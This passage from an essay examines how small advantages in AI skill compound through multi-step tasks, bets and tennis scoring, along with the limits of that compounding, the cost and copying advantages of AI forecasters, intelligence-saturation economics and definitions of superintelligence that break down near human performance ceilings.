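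Differences in skill can also compound across levels of planning. Second Thoughts' *Intermediate Superintelligence* describes a programmer whose plan has twice as many steps as it needs and who takes twice as long on each step, so the project takes four times as long. Large projects have many more than two levels of planning.

Betting is a second example. Suppose a prediction market puts many events at 50%, and a machine can pick out some that really have a 54% chance. Forecasting 54% for these improves the expected Brier score only from 0.25 to 0.2484. But suppose the machine bets on them at even odds and stakes 8% of its money each time, which is the share that makes money grow fastest with this advantage. In a typical run of 1,000 bets it will win 540 and lose 460, which multiplies its money by

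1.08⁵⁴⁰ × 0.92⁴⁶⁰ ≈ 25.

About one run in ten would still end with a loss. If the machine had the same advantage but staked 16%, it would typically finish with about as much as it started with, because each loss would be so large.

Contests reward the better player even when the difference in skill is small. Tennis magnifies a small advantage at three levels, because points decide games, games decide sets and sets decide the match. The table assumes that a player has the same chance of winning every point, whoever serves.

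| Points won | Games won | Sets won | Best-of-five matches won |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 52% | 55% | 64% | 75% |
| 55% | 62% | 82% | 95% |

A player who wins 55% of points loses nearly half of them, but wins about 19 matches out of 20.

### Where the compounding stops

These calculations assume that each step, bet or point is independent of the others. Suppose a worker misunderstands one job in 100 and gets every step of it wrong, but does the rest perfectly. This worker also gets 99% of steps right, but finishes 99% of jobs, so getting 99.9% of steps right would raise the share of jobs finished by less than one percentage point. A thousand bets that all depend on the same election amount to one large bet.

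Markets also adjust when a trader gains an advantage. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes a conversation with the developer who had turned $35 into nearly $2 million on Kalshi. He was asked whether another seven months would bring him $200 billion, and he said no, because his AI had already taken the easy money and people with similar AIs were starting to compete with him. The advantage in a contest likewise disappears once both sides have the same machine.

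Some decisions happen only once. A government deciding whether to go to war can't average its results over a thousand wars. If its advisers are right 54% of the time instead of 50%, it will make the right choice in four more of every 100 such decisions, but it may face only one. Even so, if the right choice is worth £1 billion more than the wrong one, those four percentage points are worth £40 million on average. But nobody could tell from one outcome whether the advice was good.

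### What a machine at the human level can still change

Even if AI forecasters never become more accurate than the best people, they would still be much faster and cheaper to use. Alexander asked an AI forecaster from FutureSearch whether the rate of colds in the United States would halve by 2040. It answered in five minutes, cited 212 sources and cost $8. He says a team of human superforecasters would take weeks and cost tens of thousands of dollars. At $8 each, $20,000 would buy 2,500 AI forecasts.

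The AI put the chance at 7%, a rival AI said 8.8%, and a human superforecaster said 5–10%. Their agreement is reassuring but doesn't show they are right, because all three may have relied on the same evidence.

At $8, people can ask about things for which they would never hire a team, such as whether a charity they have just read about is likely to succeed. They can also ask again whenever the news changes. Alexander is pessimistic about whether they would act on the answers, and gives himself as an example. Two AI forecasters put the chance of a US–China treaty to slow down AI, a cause his movement supports, at 1% and 2.2%. He decided that this was probably not the kind of question they were good at.

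A machine's costs can keep falling after its performance has stopped improving. Genewein and colleagues estimate that better hardware and more efficient programs cut the computing cost of a fixed AI task at least fourfold each year. At that rate, a task that needs $1 billion of computing today would cost about $15,000 in eight years and less than $1,000 in ten. The $8 forecast would cost less than a cent in five years. They caution that more advanced AI may need much more computing, and that in areas such as cyber-defence, attackers and defenders may both use far more computing as prices fall.

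Training a human expert takes years, and the expert can then do only one job at a time. An AI system can be copied along with everything it has learned, so a hospital could have its best AI diagnostician on every ward, day and night. Second Thoughts points out that a team of AIs would never have to wait for the one member who understands part of a project, because the team could copy that member. The machines also wouldn't get tired or ill. The essay suggests that such advantages might make AIs several times as productive as people of equal intelligence.

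Copies of a machine have the same faults. Suppose 1,000 firms each have a human adviser who gives bad advice on one day in 100. On an average day, ten firms get bad advice. If they all switch to copies of a machine that makes half as many mistakes, but the copies all make them on the same days, then about once every 200 days all 1,000 firms get bad advice, and on other days none do. The firms get better advice on average, but the economy might cope more easily with ten scattered mistakes a day than with a thousand at once.

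### When physical inputs are scarce

Kording and Marinescu (2025), in *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*, argue that adding intelligence to an economy brings smaller and smaller gains if physical inputs stay the same. This would be true even if machines far exceeded people at every mental task. Kording, in *Intelligence saturation*, gives the example of a baseball player who couldn't reach every ball even with an infinitely smart brain, because some are too far away or too fast. Building also takes time. Manufacturing projects worth more than $100 million take an average of 25.6 months to complete, according to Transformer's *The key detail everyone’s getting wrong about AI and the economy*.

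Kording and Marinescu's model calculates output, Y, from a physical input, P, and an intelligence input, I:

Y = [τP^ρ + (1 − τ)I^ρ]^(1/ρ).

Here τ is the weight of the physical input, and ρ depends on how easily one input can replace the other. If ρ is negative, the inputs are complements, meaning each is of limited use without enough of the other. If ρ is between 0 and 1, they are substitutes. In the table, both inputs start at one unit and only intelligence increases. The table uses the paper's main value of ρ (−0.67) and an alternative (0.25), with τ at 0.2.

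| Intelligence input | Output if complements | Output if substitutes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 4.4 | 6.9 |
| 100 | 8.7 | 56 |
| 1,000 | 10.5 | 487 |
| Unlimited | 11.2 | Unlimited |

In the first case, the gains from intelligence run out, but only after output has grown elevenfold. That limit depends heavily on τ, which Kording and Marinescu chose for illustration. At the lowest value they tried, the limit would be about 32 times the starting output, and at the highest, about 5 times. Nobody has directly measured ρ either, so they used a figure for how easily capital and labour replace each other in American manufacturing.

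They support their argument with evidence from earlier technology. Computers and telecommunications became far cheaper, but they added at most one percentage point a year to economic growth, even at their peak in the 1990s and 2000s. In a 2024 survey, American workers reported that generative AI was saving them time equal to 1.4% of all work. These figures are consistent with the theory, but also with slow adoption of a technology that later has large effects.

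Better AI could help design factories and robots, so the physical input needn't stay fixed. Kording and Marinescu expect this physical improvement to be slow compared with progress in computing. The average price of an industrial robot fell from over $100,000 in 1995 to about $20,000 in 2025, and the decline is slowing.

The model only requires AI to replace people in more tasks, not to do any task better than they do. In the paper's main simulation, wages rise at first as AI takes over intelligence tasks, then fall as workers crowd into physical jobs. If the amount of AI doubles every six months, wages instead rise and then level off. So machines that only match people could greatly change what people do and earn, even if smarter machines would add little to the economy.

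### Definitions that no machine could meet

Many definitions of advanced AI require it to do better than people, which is impossible on tasks that people already do perfectly. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) asked AI researchers when unaided machines would be able to do every task "better and more cheaply than human workers". The combined answers gave a 50% chance by 2047. Taken literally, this definition can never be met, because no machine can get better results at noughts and crosses than a competent adult.

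The researchers presumably didn't take the question so literally, but someone who thinks people are near the ceiling of forecasting has to decide whether an equally good but cheaper forecast counts. Respondents were told to ignore any intrinsic advantage of being human, as in jury service, but there was no similar exception for tasks people have mastered. The answers were also very sensitive to wording. Researchers who were asked about all occupations instead of all tasks gave a 50% chance by 2116.

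Google DeepMind researchers proposed a scale called "Levels of AGI" in *Position* (2023), which measures artificial general intelligence (AGI) against skilled adults. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute lists the top two levels as "virtuoso", at or above the 99th percentile, and "superhuman", which means outperforming everyone. A perfect noughts-and-crosses program can never be superhuman, because it only ties with other perfect players. Whether it is a virtuoso depends on how one counts ties. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) reproduces the scale's examples of narrow superhuman systems, including Stockfish and AlphaZero, which both play games where human play was well below the ceiling.

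*An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025) requires a superintelligence to have a statistically significant lead over teams of experts in every type of task tested. This is impossible where the experts are at the ceiling. Elsewhere it can be too easy, because a machine that is only slightly better can pass if the test is long enough. For example, if the difference between machine and expert scores has a standard deviation of 0.2 from question to question, an average lead of 0.01 becomes significant after about 1,600 questions.

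Other definitions allow exceptions. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, quotes OpenAI's charter, which describes AGI as outperforming people at "most economically valuable work". Genewein and colleagues require superintelligence to exceed large groups of experts on "virtually all" tasks. These exceptions are enough if few tasks have ceilings near the human level. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that many do, a machine could do every task as well as possible and still not qualify.

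*Exploring the Constraints on Artificial General Intelligence* (2022) avoids this problem for games. It defines a superhuman machine as one that outperforms a human player in at least one game, never does worse than that player in any, and never uses a strategy that experts judge to be below average. This definition allows ties, and winning at only one game is an easy requirement. But the strict ban on doing worse means that a single weakness, such as KataGo's trouble with ring-shaped groups, could disqualify a machine that was better at everything else.

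A more useful definition would require a machine to be at least as good as the best people at every task, and clearly better wherever there is substantial room to improve on them. The survey's question could be when machines will do every task "at least as well, and more cheaply". Where researchers have estimated the ceiling, they could also report how much of the gap between the best people and the ceiling a machine has closed. If the best people have a Brier score of 0.22 and the lowest achievable score is 0.21, a machine that scores 0.212 has closed 80% of the gap. The estimate of the lowest achievable score would have to be independent of the machine's results, or its developer could call any plateau a ceiling.

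Machines could also exceed people in breadth. Genewein and colleagues say that a system that matched human experts across a broad range of tasks, but surpassed them in none, would arguably be a form of superintelligence. No person is an expert in everything, so such a system would have a range of abilities that no individual has, even if every task had a ceiling at the human level.

### Extending a trend towards a ceiling

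A ceiling can make steady progress look like a slowdown. If the best possible score on a benchmark is 90% and each year's AI models halve the distance to it, each year's gain is half the previous year's.

| Year | Score | Distance from 90% | Distance from 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 40 | 50 |
| 1 | 70% | 20 | 30 |
| 2 | 80% | 10 | 20 |
| 3 | 85% | 5 | 15 |
| 4 | 87.5% | 2.5 | 12.5 |

Someone who extended a straight line through the first two scores would predict an impossible 110% in year 3. Someone who thought the ceiling was 100% would see the error rate fall by 40% in the first year but only 17% in the last, and might conclude that AI research was running out of ideas. Only someone who knew the ceiling was 90% would see that progress had been steady.

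The same uncertainty affects forecasts about AI forecasters. Alexander says AI is improving by 0.9 points a month on his scale. At that rate, the best AI forecasters would pass professionals in about six months, but would take more than two years to reach his lowest estimate of the ceiling and five years to reach his highest. He expects we will know within two years whether AI will go well beyond people, but even if AI improved steadily over that time, we couldn't tell which estimate was closer.

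We can't tell from growth in computing power either. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective computing power, which includes gains from better algorithms, grows about tenfold a year, but no amount of it raises a task's ceiling.

Near a ceiling, the cost of reaching a given score or the length of the jobs a machine can finish is more informative than the score itself. If a machine improves from 99% to 99.9% accuracy on single steps, its benchmark score will barely change. But if its mistakes are independent, the longest job it can finish at least half the time will grow from 68 steps to 692.
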